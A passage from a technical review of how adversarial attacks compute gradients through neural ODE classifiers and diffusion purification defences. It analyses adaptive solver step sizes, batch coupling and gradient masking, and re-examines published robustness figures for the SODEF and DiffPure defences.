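| Algebraically reversible, any depth | Two states and one step's activations | Inverting each step | Exact, but contraction magnifies rounding errors |
| EES scheme, any depth | One state and one step's activations | Approximate reverse steps | Approximate, close when steps are short |
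| Implicit, for stiff models, converged | One state per step | Implicit function theorem | Exact up to the error in the root |
| Implicit, stopped after a few iterations | One state per step and the activations of one step's iterations | Backpropagation through the iterations | Exact |
| Any, with mild dynamics and a tight tolerance | One state per step | Adjoint method with stored states | Approximate |
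| Any, with mild dynamics and little memory | Final state only | Adjoint method with backward reconstruction | Approximate, unreliable under stiffness or strong contraction |

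## Adaptive step sizes and what the gradient leaves out

Backpropagating through a replay of an adaptive solver's accepted steps gives the exact gradient of the solver's output with the step sizes held fixed. This gradient leaves out how the step sizes depend on the image. The solver takes slightly different steps on a perturbed image, and sometimes a different number of them.

### The step-size rule

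Let e be the difference between an adaptive solver's two estimates of the next state. For a state with m components, the solver condenses e into one number:

$$\text{err} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{e_i}{\text{atol} + \text{rtol}\cdot\max(|z_{n,i}|,\,|z_{n+1,i}|)}\right)^2},$$

where atol and rtol are the absolute and relative tolerances. The solver accepts the step if err is at most 1 and otherwise retries from $z_n$. In both cases, the size of the next trial is

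$$h_{\text{new}} = h\cdot\min\Big(10,\ \max\big(0.9\,\text{err}^{-1/p},\ 0.2\big)\Big),$$

with p = 5 for DOPRI5, 3 for the third-order solver BOSH3 and 2 for adaptive Heun. The safety factor 0.9 makes the next trial likely to pass, and the limits 10 and 0.2 stop the step size from changing too fast. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, give the rule in this form. Pal, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Opening the Blackbox*, describe a common variant, the PI controller, which also uses the error of the previous step.

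The error depends on the state, so every step size is a function of z(0), and therefore of the image.

### The derivative through the step sizes

If the loss L is written as a function of z(0) and the accepted step sizes $h_0, \dots, h_{N-1}$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{dz(0)} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial z(0)}\bigg|_{h\ \text{fixed}}}_{\text{frozen steps}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{n}\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_n}\,\frac{dh_n}{dz(0)}}_{\text{through the step sizes}}.$$

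The second term is usually small because the exact solution at time T doesn't depend on the steps used to reach it. $\partial L/\partial h_n$ therefore measures only how the solver's error changes with the step size. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ the term is normally negligible, but at 0.1, the default in Huang and colleagues' experiments, it can be larger than the first term.

In one extreme example, dz/dt = −2z and T = 1. The solver is adaptive Heun with both tolerances set to 0.1. It first tries a step of size 1 and shortens its last step to end exactly at T. The exact gradient of the ODE is e⁻², about 0.14, for every input.

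| Input z(0) | Accepted steps | Output | Gradient, frozen steps | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.0500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | 0.846, 0.154 | 0.0328 | 0.55 | −0.27 |
| 0.07 | 0.787, 0.213 | 0.0309 | 0.44 | −0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.0309 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 0.37 | 0.387, 0.387, 0.226 | 0.0665 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

At an input of 0.07, the gradient with step sizes held fixed is positive, but the model's output falls when the input rises slightly. A larger input increases the error of the first trial step, so the solver chooses a shorter first step. The shorter step is more accurate and lowers the output towards the exact value of 0.0095. This decrease outweighs the increase that the larger input causes directly.

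### What each method includes

The adjoint method leaves out the gradient term that passes through the step sizes because the differential equation has no step sizes. Pal and colleagues make the same point about the solver's stages, whose values come from the chosen steps rather than from the ODE. Differentiating the error estimate therefore requires differentiating the solver.

Checkpointing with replayed steps, as in ACA, includes only the gradient term that holds the step sizes fixed, and so does the symplectic adjoint. Direct backpropagation also includes the term from changes in the step sizes, if the framework records the arithmetic of the step-size rule. In the recorded graph, each accepted step size depends on the trials before it, including rejected ones. Zhuang and colleagues object that this long chain can make gradients vanish or explode. This is a reasonable concern for training,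 but in exact arithmetic, backpropagating through the chain gives the true local derivative of the deployed model.

Pal and colleagues note that automatically differentiating a solver is equivalent to discrete sensitivity analysis, which derives the backward recursion for the solver's steps by hand. If the program chooses the step sizes in advance, both are also equivalent to ordinary backpropagation through a fixed-step solver, because preset steps have zero derivative with respect to the input and the second term vanishes. For an adaptive solver, the equivalence with fixed-step backpropagation holds only after the attacker freezes the steps.

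Current libraries mostly detach the step-size rule. The June 2025 code of *torchdiffeq* (Chen, 2021) turns off gradient recording inside the function that computes the next step size. A separate function chooses the size of the first trial step from z(0) and f with gradient recording left on, so some gradient flows through the first step unless the calling code blocks it. If the solver rejects that trial, the detached rule chooses the replacement and this gradient disappears. An attacker can remove it in every case by recording the first step size and passing it back through the `first_step` option, which leaves the output unchanged.

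The PyTorch library torchdyn also turns off recording for the step update. In JAX, Diffrax's step controller blocks the gradient too, according to the documentation of lyapax, a package that computes Lyapunov exponents. The same documentation states that JAX cannot run reverse-mode differentiation through a loop whose length depends on the data, so a hand-written adaptive solver raises an error instead of returning a gradient.

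| Gradient method | Term with frozen steps | Term through the step sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method, stored or reconstructed states | Approximated by the exact ODE's gradient | No |
| Replay of accepted steps | Yes | No |
| Direct backpropagation, step rule recorded | Yes | Yes |
| Direct backpropagation, step rule detached | Yes | No |
| Direct backpropagation in torchdiffeq, June 2025 | Yes | At most for the first step |

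Library versions also differ in the rule itself, so two solvers called adaptive Heun compute different functions. An older copy of the code, quoted on Snyk's *How to use the torchdiffeq._impl.misc._compute_error_ratio function in torchdiffeq*, uses p = 5 where the rule above has p = 2. After a trial with err = 4, the older code shrinks the step to 0.68 of its size instead of 0.45. This solver's error scales like h², so the retry has an error of about 1.9 and fails again.

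At the end of the solve, the dense-output function in Chen's code steps past the requested time T and reads the state from a fourth-order polynomial fitted to the last step. If a model interpolates this way, a replay that shortens the last step to end at T would differentiate a slightly different function from the one the model computes.

### Jumps at rejected steps

The acceptance test either passes or fails, which makes the output discontinuous. In the example above, the first trial passes for inputs up to about 0.0526. At that input, the output drops from 0.053 to 0.035 because the solver replaces one step of size 1 with steps of 0.9 and 0.1. The derivative exists on both sides of the threshold, but automatic differentiation follows only the branch the solver took, so an attacker cannot detect the drop even from an exact gradient.

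Such a jump is roughly as large as the error the solver tolerates per step, carried forward to time T, so it shrinks with the tolerance. It matters to an attack when it is comparable to the increase in loss from one PGD step. An attacker who starts at 0.05 and wants a larger output follows the exact gradient to 0.06, where the output is a third smaller.

The number of steps can change without a jump in the output. If a step ends just short of T, the solver adds a very short one, and the output changes continuously as that extra step grows from zero, with at most a kink.

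An attacker may therefore do better with the gradient of a smoother copy of the model, using the same weights, while testing every candidate on the deployed model. Two kinds of copy are useful:

- A copy with fixed steps, for example the steps the solver accepted on the clean image. It has no rejections, and it matches the deployed model exactly at the starting point.
- A copy with a much tighter tolerance. Its jumps are tiny, and its gradient follows the trend of the ODE.

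The best gradient to use depends on the attack budget. In the example, an attacker who starts from an input of 0.07 wants to raise the output from 0.0309. With a budget of 0.02, the full local gradient correctly points towards lower inputs, and an input of 0.05 gives an output of 0.0500. The frozen-step gradient and the ODE's gradient both point towards higher inputs, and an input of 0.09 lowers the output to 0.0303. With a budget of 0.3, following the local gradient to lower inputs raises the output to at most about 0.053, just below the threshold. The ODE's gradient leads to an input of 0.37 and an output of 0.0665.

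In general, the exact local gradient describes small moves, and the smooth copy describes moves that cross several jumps. The copy can also be misleading, because the output of a deployed solver with a loose tolerance may be far from the ODE's exact solution. In this example, the solver's output at 0.07 is more than three times the exact value.

### Steps shared across a batch

The error norm averages over all components of the state, and in torchdiffeq the state tensor normally holds a whole batch. The solver therefore takes the same steps for all images. If the images in a batch of B have individual errors $\text{err}_1, \dots, \text{err}_B$, the solver tests

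$$\text{err} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\text{err}_b^2} \le 1.$$

Suppose 127 images have an error of 0.5 and one has an error of 12. The batch error is 1.17, so the solver rejects the step for the whole batch, although 127 of the images would have passed alone. If the other 127 errors are negligible, one difficult image can have an error of up to √128, or about 11, and the step still passes. Solved alone, that image would get shorter steps and a different output.

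The prediction for an image therefore depends on which other images are in the batch. An adversarial example found in a batch of 128 can fail when the model classifies it alone, especially at a loose tolerance, and the reverse can also happen. Attack code often drops images once the attack succeeds on them, which changes the solver's steps for the remaining images. The threat model has to specify what batches the deployed model receives, and the final check should use the same kind of batch.

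Batch coupling also affects the gradient. Attackers usually add up the losses of all images and call backpropagation once, which is correct only if no image affects another's loss. With frozen steps this holds (apart from layers such as batch normalisation in training mode). If the framework records the step-size rule, the gradient for image j contains an additional term

$$\Big(\sum_{b}\frac{\partial L_b}{\partial h}\Big)\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}$$

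for each step size h. Each image has only a small influence on h, of order 1/B, but the sum runs over B losses, so the term does not fade in large batches. It rewards image j for changing the steps in ways that harm other images. That is a legitimate attack only if the attacker controls the whole batch.

An adaptive backward solve of the adjoint equation couples the images in the same way, so the gradient for one image depends on the others even if the forward solver uses fixed steps.

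Not every library shares steps across a batch. An example in torchode's *step size controllers* passes the solver a separate initial step size for each element of the batch.

### Huang and colleagues' stabilised networks

Huang and colleagues blame adaptive step sizes for a case of gradient masking. They designed an ODE block with two states, x and z:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(-W^{\top}z - \gamma x), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \sigma(Wx - \gamma z).$$

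The block's output is z at the end time, σ is a strictly increasing activation function and γ is a small damping constant. Without σ and γ, the system is linear, and the two weight matrices together form a skew-symmetric matrix. The exact solution then rotates the combined state without changing its length, so a perturbation neither grows nor shrinks. Huang and colleagues extend this to the nonlinear block with a theorem that small input changes cause only small output changes, however long the integration time.

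The theorem offers less protection than it appears to. It requires γ > 0, but the experiments set γ = 0 by default. The proof relies on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each state, which do not bound the growth of a perturbation when the Jacobian changes along the trajectory. Even if the ODE is stable, the solver may not be. If a component rotates at rate ω, one Euler step of size 1 multiplies its length by √(1 + ω²), which is greater than 1.

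They trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, using DOPRI5 at a tolerance of 0.1. SONet uses the block throughout a ten-layer ResNet, and SOBlock uses it only in place of the first convolution. The baseline was the same ResNet trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The main attack was PGD with ε = 0.031 and steps of 0.003, starting from the original image. They also ran the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which replaces cross-entropy with a hinge loss on the class scores, and SPSA, which needs no gradient because it estimates the direction from changes in the loss under random perturbations.

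| Network, 64 channels | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| ResNet with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

Under PGD with 20 steps, the ODE networks look more robust than the adversarially trained baseline and have higher clean accuracy. The other attacks reverse the robustness ranking. The baseline's accuracy under CW is close to its accuracy under PGD, which suggests that the CW attack respected the budget. SPSA is weak against the baseline, leaving 65.97% accuracy, yet on SOBlock it breaks most of the images that PGD could not. Smaller 32-channel versions fell to 0% under CW and to 2.5–7.6% under SPSA.

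To find the cause, Huang and colleagues compared solvers, this time with SOBlock built on a much larger network, a Wide ResNet. They also tested ODENet, an ordinary neural ODE classifier without the skew-symmetric design. Clean accuracy was 92–94% for SOBlock and 87–88% for ODENet.

| Solver | Tolerance | SOBlock, PGD 20 / 1,000 | ODENet, PGD 20 / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, one step | – | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
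| RK4, one step | – | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| DOPRI5 | 0.1 | 71.20% / 63.20% | 42.69% / 13.14% |
| DOPRI5 | 0.01 | 64.66% / 46.40% | 37.20% / 8.36% |
| DOPRI5 | 0.001 | 63.87% / 46.20% | 36.19% / 7.75% |
| BOSH3 | 0.1 | 66.00% / 52.84% | – |
| BOSH3 | 0.01 | 67.06% / 59.74% | – |
| BOSH3 | 0.001 | 65.03% / 55.31% | – |
| Adaptive Heun | 0.1 | 61.16% / 55.84% | – |
| Adaptive Heun | 0.01 | 63.95% / 53.79% | – |
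| Adaptive Heun | 0.001 | 57.68% / 45.33% | – |

All networks with adaptive solvers had some robustness to PGD, while those with fixed-step solvers had none. Huang and colleagues conclude that the adaptive step sizes perturb the gradients, more so at looser tolerances. As evidence, they recorded the times at which DOPRI5 placed its steps in ODENet during an attack. At a tolerance of 0.1, the first step ended at 0.262 in the first PGD iteration and at 0.244 after 1,000 iterations. At 0.001, it moved from 0.097 to 0.094, and the solver needed one more step by the end. In slides on the same work, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2021) describe the changing steps as "confounding the gradients for PGD attacks".

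### Testing the step-size explanation

The PGD figures for SONet and SOBlock are far too high. Two attacks that work differently found adversarial examples for most of the images that PGD had failed to break. The claim that adaptive step sizes are the cause has much weaker support.

Huang and colleagues trained a separate model for each row of the solver comparison, so the rows differ in their weights as well as their solvers. The fixed-step solvers also took a single step of size 1, torchdiffeq's default when given only the start and end times, while the recorded DOPRI5 solves took two to four steps. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of adaptive steps from that of shorter ones. The paper does not test the same trained weights with their accepted steps frozen, which would have separated the two.

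The tolerance results only partly fit the explanation. The gradient term that passes through the step sizes shrinks with the solver's error, so a tolerance 100 times tighter should remove most of the masking it causes. With DOPRI5, SOBlock's accuracy under 1,000 PGD steps fell from 63% to 46% when the tolerance went from 0.1 to 0.01, and was still 46% at 0.001. With BOSH3, accuracy shows no steady trend. Huang and colleagues suggest that low-order solvers train inaccurately when the tolerance is too loose, but clean accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across tolerances for BOSH3 and adaptive Heun. Each figure comes from one model, with no spread reported over repeated training runs, so differences of a few points may be noise.

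The shifting steps are not harmful in themselves, because PGD recomputes the gradient at every iteration with the steps the solver takes at that point. Any harm must come from the missing term or from jumps. The extra step at the tolerance of 0.001 is poor evidence of a jump because it was only 0.019 long, as happens when the previous step ends just short of T.

The CW attack is the strongest evidence against the explanation. It also uses gradients that pass through the same solver, so it should have failed too if those gradients were useless, but it reduced SOBlock's accuracy to 0%. PGD's failure therefore probably comes partly from the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient becomes tiny when a network is very confident. The loss can't be the whole reason, since PGD with the same loss broke every fixed-step model. Huang and colleagues did not report CW or SPSA results for the Wide ResNet models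 in the solver comparison, so those models' true robust accuracy is unknown.

Huang and colleagues do not state in their paper how the attack computed its gradients. The README published with their code lists torchdiffeq 0.0.1, PyTorch 1.3.0 and an attack batch size of 100, but it does not name the gradient method either. The method depends on whether the model code calls `odeint` or `odeint_adjoint`, and the two lead to different explanations.

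If the attack backpropagated through the solver, it probably had a nearly exact gradient. Zhuang and colleagues, who used Chen's DOPRI5 at about that time, describe direct backpropagation as including the step-size search. PGD would then have failed despite following the correct local gradient, because of jumps, a rough loss surface or a saturated loss. The attack would have needed a smoother copy of the model or a different loss, rather than a more exact gradient.

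If the attack used the adjoint method, a different mechanism could explain most of the results. The current version of torchdiffeq reuses the forward tolerances for the backward solve unless the user changes them. Cross-entropy gradients can be far below an absolute tolerance of 0.1 or even 0.001, so the loss of error control described for contracting fields could occur here too. A fixed-step solver does not have this problem, because the adjoint equation is linear in a and scaling a(T) down leaves the relative error unchanged. The hinge loss of the CW attack gives a much larger a(T), so the tolerance does control the error. This mechanism would explain why PGD succeeded on fixed-step models but failed on adaptive ones, why CW succeeded, and why tightening the tolerance to 0.001 helped so little. A rerun on the same weights that changes only the gradient method would test this hypothesis.

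## Published attacks repeated with a different gradient

Published attacks on two defences come closer than Huang and colleagues' experiments to comparing gradient methods on one trained model. Three groups attacked SODEF, a neural ODE defence, each in a different way. DiffPure cleans images with a diffusion model before classifying them, and its reported robustness fell by about 25 percentage points when attackers stopped using the adjoint method.

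### How SODEF works

*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2021) presents SODEF, which is added to the end of an existing classifier. A feature extractor turns the image into a vector z(0), a small neural ODE transforms z(0) into z(T), and a fixed linear layer computes the class scores from z(T).

An equilibrium point is a state z* with f(z*) = 0, so a trajectory that starts there stays there. It is stable if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian at z* has a negative real part, because a small displacement then dies out over time. If the features of every image sat at such a point, a small enough adversarial displacement would fade before it reached the final layer. SODEF's training therefore pushes the features z(0) towards three conditions, where J is the Jacobian of f at z(0):

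$$\|f(z(0))\| \approx 0, \qquad J_{ii} < 0, \qquad |J_{ii}| > \sum_{j\neq i}|J_{ij}|.$$

The second and third conditions guarantee eigenvalues with negative real parts. But Kang and colleagues prove that no continuous f can make every point in an open region of features a stable equilibrium, because f would have to be zero throughout the region, and so would its Jacobian. The training loss also sums the third condition over all rows of J, so smaller values in some rows can offset violations in others. Where the conditions hold, the field is contracting, which makes backward reconstruction unreliable.

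The experiment that other groups repeated uses CIFAR-10. The extractor is a Wide ResNet that Kang and colleagues took, already trained with TRADES, and froze after removing its last layer. They appended a SODEF layer with T = 5 and ran AutoAttack with ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Uses gradients | TRADES alone | TRADES with SODEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | – | 85.48% | 85.18% |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | Yes | 56.08% | 70.90% |
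| APGD, scale-free loss | Yes | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB | Yes | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square Attack | No | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | – | 53.69% | 57.76% |

The main result is the gain from 53.69% to 57.76%, but the results of the individual attacks give reason to doubt it. Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks against TRADES alone and the strongest against SODEF. Adding the ODE layer reduced the effectiveness of Square Attack by three points and that of the three gradient attacks by 10 to 29 points. FAB broke only about 2% of the images. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of gradient masking, one of which is a black-box attack outperforming white-box attacks.

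### Croce and colleagues bypass the ODE layer

Croce and colleagues attacked the same model without computing any gradient through the ODE. They generated adversarial examples for the TRADES classifier alone and tested them on the full SODEF model. This is reasonable because the two models share every layer up to the features, and an image whose features have moved far into another class's region is likely to end up in that class after the ODE too.

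Kang and colleagues had already tried a transfer attack of this kind, using the images that AutoAttack returned for the TRADES classifier. Croce and colleagues identify two weaknesses in it. First, AutoAttack returns the original image when the model already misclassifies it or when no attack succeeds. TRADES has about 85% clean and 54% robust accuracy, so roughly two thirds of the transferred images were unperturbed. Second, AutoAttack stops perturbing an image once the predicted label changes, so its successful examples lie just across the decision boundary and may not fool a slightly different model.

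Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD for 100 iterations on every image, with three different losses, to make the TRADES classifier as wrong as possible. They counted an image as broken if any of the resulting examples fooled SODEF. On 1,000 test images, the results were:

| Threat model | TRADES alone, AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred AutoAttack images | SODEF, transferred APGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
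| ∞-norm, ε = 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| 2-norm, ε = 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

SODEF's advantage disappears under the better transfer attack. Its accuracy is slightly lower than that of TRADES alone, but only by 17 and 9 images out of 1,000, which is weak evidence that SODEF does harm. There is much stronger evidence that the original figure of 57.76% was too high, because 52.2% is 5.6 points lower and the near-identical TRADES results confirm that the 1,000 images were not unusually easy to attack.

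### Lee and Kim differentiate the solver

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reran the standard version of AutoAttack on SODEF, this time backpropagating through the solver. Accuracy fell to 49.28%, 8.5 points below the original figure and 4.4 points below TRADES alone. They also report that the original SODEF code used the adjoint method, which Kang and colleagues do not mention in their paper.

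The three evaluations differ in more than the gradient:

| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient through the ODE | TRADES alone | With SODEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 53.69% | 57.76% |
| Croce and colleagues | APGD examples made for TRADES | None | 53.9% | 52.2% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Backpropagation through the solver | 53.69% | 49.28% |

The first and third rows use the same attack and the same budget, so the gradient method is the most likely explanation for the drop from 57.76% to 49.28%. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it would perform about the same in both runs, and the additional broken images must come from the three gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues' result independently supports this, because it shows that the adjoint-based attack had missed many adversarial examples.

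Lee and Kim probably measured only the 49.28% and copied their figures for TRADES alone and for the adjoint attack from Kang and colleagues, since these match to the second decimal. A different library version, solver tolerance or batch size could therefore account for part of the difference between the two attacks' results. Lee and Kim could have settled this by rerunning the adjoint attack in the same code, or by reporting Square Attack separately, since a change in its result would have revealed a change in the model or the solver. The comparison also does not separate the effects of reconstruction errors, loose tolerances and the mismatch between the adjoint equation and the solver's steps, so it cannot identify which flaw in the adjoint gradient mattered.

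The 49.28% figure is still an upper bound. None of these three evaluations combined the transferred examples with the backpropagation attack, and doing so would probably cause a few more images to be misclassified.

### Longer integration times

Kang and colleagues reported much larger gains with longer integration times, and neither re-evaluation covers those models. For this experiment they used an extractor with no adversarial training and attacked it in the 2-norm with ε = 0.5. The CIFAR-10 results for selected values of T are:

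| T | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, scale-free | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.10% | 3.52% | 8.20% | 26.95% | 73.95% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 95.05% | 8.59% | 9.49% | 95.05% | 80.30% | 3.34% |
| 6 | 95.00% | 12.59% | 11.58% | 95.00% | 80.62% | 4.52% |
| 7 | 94.92% | 73.05% | 71.06% | 94.92% | 81.30% | 24.22% |
| 8 | 95.10% | 92.41% | 92.19% | 95.10% | 80.86% | 80.16% |
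| 10 | 95.02% | 92.67% | 91.80% | 95.02% | 85.55% | 82.81% |

Between T = 6 and T = 8, accuracy under both APGD attacks rises from about 12% to 92%, while accuracy under Square Attack stays near 81%. From T = 5 onwards, FAB breaks no images. The gradients probably stopped working, as they can in a contracting field, where reconstruction errors grow quickly with T. If the models had become that much more robust, Square Attack should also have become less effective.

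AutoAttack's 80.16% at T = 8 therefore comes almost entirely from Square Attack. Square Attack is weak at this budget, since it leaves the T = 1 model with 73.95% accuracy, while the full ensemble reduces that model's accuracy to 0.10%. Taken at face value, the 82.81% at T = 10 would be higher than the accuracy of the best adversarially trained networks in Lee and Kim's comparison. Those networks reach 78.80% and 82.32% under AutoAttack at the same budget, and the second is much larger.

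Some of these figures are also inconsistent. At T = 7, the four attacks, run separately, break 21.87%, 23.86%, 0% and 13.62% of the images. Together they can break at most 59.35%, which would leave at least 35.57% correctly classified, but the table gives 24.22% for AutoAttack. The separate runs may have used different images, or the adaptive solver may have given different predictions in different batches.

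### Kang and colleagues' own checks for masking

Kang and colleagues tested for gradient masking twice, with opposite results. In the main paper, they attacked a CIFAR-10 SODEF model with examples generated on a ResNet-18 without an ODE layer. These transferred PGD examples reduced accuracy to 34%, compared with 55.59% for the direct PGD attack. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that gradient masking is a possible reason for the difference.

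In the supplement, Kang, Song and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller model and two substitute networks. This time the direct attack was stronger, leaving 29.2% accuracy compared with 43.9% and 51.3% for the transferred examples. They concluded that the ODE block does not mask gradients. But the smaller model uses f(z) = −CCᵀz, which is linear, so errors in the reconstructed state cannot affect the gradient. The test therefore provides little evidence about the nonlinear models in the main experiments.

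The supplement also compares five solvers, including Euler with steps of 0.05, and reports accuracies between 68.05% and 70.86%. This is consistent with the failure of Huang and colleagues' fixed-step models, which took a single solver step, while Kang and colleagues' models took many. The supplement also used only FGSM, which is too weak an attack to reveal much.

### Purification with a diffusion model

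The largest published differences between gradient methods come from DiffPure, a defence introduced by Nie and colleagues in 2022 that solves a stochastic differential equation. It adds noise to the incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a neural network trained to remove Gaussian noise from images) and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The added noise is meant to overwhelm the adversarial perturbation, so that denoising removes both.

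Adding the noise takes one formula,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where ε is Gaussian noise and α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. DiffPure stops at t = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, because more noise would destroy the image's content. Removing the noise means solving a stochastic differential equation, which is an ODE with fresh random noise added at every moment. A simple solver step has the form

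$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,F(x_n, t_n) + g(t_n)\sqrt{h}\,\xi_n,$$

where F contains the diffusion model and ξ_n is a random draw. The factor g depends only on time, so the noise term disappears from the derivative, and the Jacobian of the step is I + h ∂F/∂x, exactly as for an Euler step on an ODE. The random draws still matter because they determine the states at which the Jacobian is evaluated.

The attacker doesn't know which random draws the defence will make at test time, and a single gradient reflects only one set of draws. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several sets of draws.

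DiffPure takes 100 denoising steps of 0.001, each of which calls a large network. Storing the activations of all these calls was impractical (Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB of memory), so Nie and colleagues used a version of the adjoint method for stochastic equations. They reported robust accuracies of 70.64% and 71.29% on CIFAR-10 with two sizes of classifier, which seemed to put DiffPure ahead of the best adversarially trained networks.

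### Lee and Kim's surrogate process

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint gradient with the gradient of a shorter denoising process, which they call a surrogate. This is possible because a diffusion model estimates the clean image from a noisy one at any noise level. From the estimate, the program can jump to any lower noise level s:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_s = \sqrt{\alpha_s}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_s-\sigma^2}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t) + \sigma\xi.$$

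Here ε_θ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, and σ sets how much new noise each step adds. The same total noise can therefore be removed in 100 short steps or 20 long ones. The attacker backpropagates through the 20-step process, which fits in memory, and tests the resulting images on the 100-step defence.

The surrogate gradient is the exact gradient of a slightly different function. This is the same idea as attacking an adaptive neural ODE through a fixed-step copy, except that here the copy is coarser than the deployed model.

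Lee and Kim attacked 512 test images with 200 PGD steps and 20 sets of random draws per gradient. They also tested the probability flow ODE, a deterministic variant of DiffPure. It replaces the stochastic differential equation with an ordinary differential equation that produces the same distribution of images at each noise level, so after the initial noise the defence is a neural ODE. The defence took 10 steps, few enough to backpropagate through all of them.

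| Defence | Gradient | Denoising steps in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Adjoint method | 100 | 74.38% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate | 20 | 46.84% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate | 10 | 50.12% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate | 4 | 62.93% |
| Probability flow ODE, 10 steps | Adjoint method | 10 | 70.47% |
| Probability flow ODE, 10 steps | Backpropagation through the solver | 10 | 35.96% |
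| Probability flow ODE, 10 steps | Surrogate | 4 | 36.41% |

### What the DiffPure figures compare

The drop from 74.38% to 46.84% is the most striking result, but it does not isolate the effect of the gradient method, because the surrogate also changes the number of steps. Lee and Kim note that fewer steps make the gradient less random. That alone could make the attack succeed more often, even if the adjoint gradient had been exact.

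The effect also depends on the attack. With AutoAttack on the smaller classifier, the surrogate gradient left 63.60% accuracy, 7 points below the 70.64% that Nie and colleagues had reported with the adjoint method. With PGD the difference was 27.5 points. AutoAttack is poorly suited to randomised models, and Lee and Kim gave it 100 iterations instead of 200. Testing with AutoAttack alone would have greatly understated how much the choice of gradient matters.

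The probability flow ODE is the cleaner test because both attacks used the same weights, PGD settings and step size, and differed only in gradient method. Accuracy under attack was 70.47% with the adjoint gradient and 35.96% with backpropagation. The reported standard deviations are about one point, so chance cannot explain the 34.5-point difference.

The four-step surrogate in the last row of the table differentiates a function that clearly differs from the ten-step defence, yet it is almost as effective as the exact gradient. A modest mismatch between the attacked function and the differentiated one therefore weakens the attack very little here. An accurate adjoint gradient of the underlying ODE should have worked about as well as the surrogate. The adjoint method's failure suggests a larger error, such as a badly reconstructed trajectory or a fault in the implementation. Lee and Kim blame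 the numerical solver in general terms and do not investigate further.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They attacked a defence that used one denoising formula, but took the gradients from another formula that adds a different amount of noise at each step. The mismatch weakened the attack by 1.7 to 3.4 points, far less than the 34.5 points lost by using the adjoint gradient.

### Attacks with the full gradient

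Later attacks used checkpointing, so they no longer needed a surrogate. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023; a different team from SODEF's) checkpointed every step, and its memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps. Against DiffPure with ε = 8/255, accuracy fell from 70.64% under the adjoint attack to 46.88% under DiffAttack on the smaller classifier, and from 71.29% to 45.31% on the larger one. On ImageNet, with ε = 4/255 and a ResNet-50 classifier, it fell from 40.93% to 28.13%.

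DiffAttack changes the loss as well as the gradient. It adds a term that pushes the partly denoised images away from the noisy images at the same noise level, which gives the attack a signal that doesn't have to travel back through the whole process. It also keeps perturbing images that the model already misclassifies, since a single misclassification by a randomised model may be due to chance. The drop therefore measures the effect of the whole attack, not the gradient alone. All six DiffAttack results on this version of the defence on CIFAR-10 are also multiples of 1/64, as they would be if the test set contained only 64 images, in which case each would have a standard error of about six points.

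Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, attacked DiffPure using plain PGD with a checkpointed full gradient, 200 iterations and 20 sets of draws on 512 images, which left it with 45.83% accuracy. Doubling the number of draws gave 45.64%, and separately doubling the number of iterations gave 46.16%, so the attack had stopped improving. An earlier checkpointed attack by Huanran Chen and others had left 53.52%, which Li and colleagues attribute to too few iterations or draws. An attack with an exact gradient can therefore still give an accuracy figure that is several points too high.

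Li and colleagues compare their 45.83% with Lee and Kim's surrogate result of 51.13% for the larger classifier. The surrogate reached 46.84% for the smaller classifier. The full gradient therefore improves on the surrogate by at most about five points, while both improve on the adjoint method by 20 to 28 points.

With 100 denoising steps, 200 iterations and 20 draws, the full attack calls the diffusion model 400,000 times for one image, not counting the recomputation that checkpointing needs. Lee and Kim estimated that an experiment with only 30 calls per gradient would take almost ten days on one A100 GPU.

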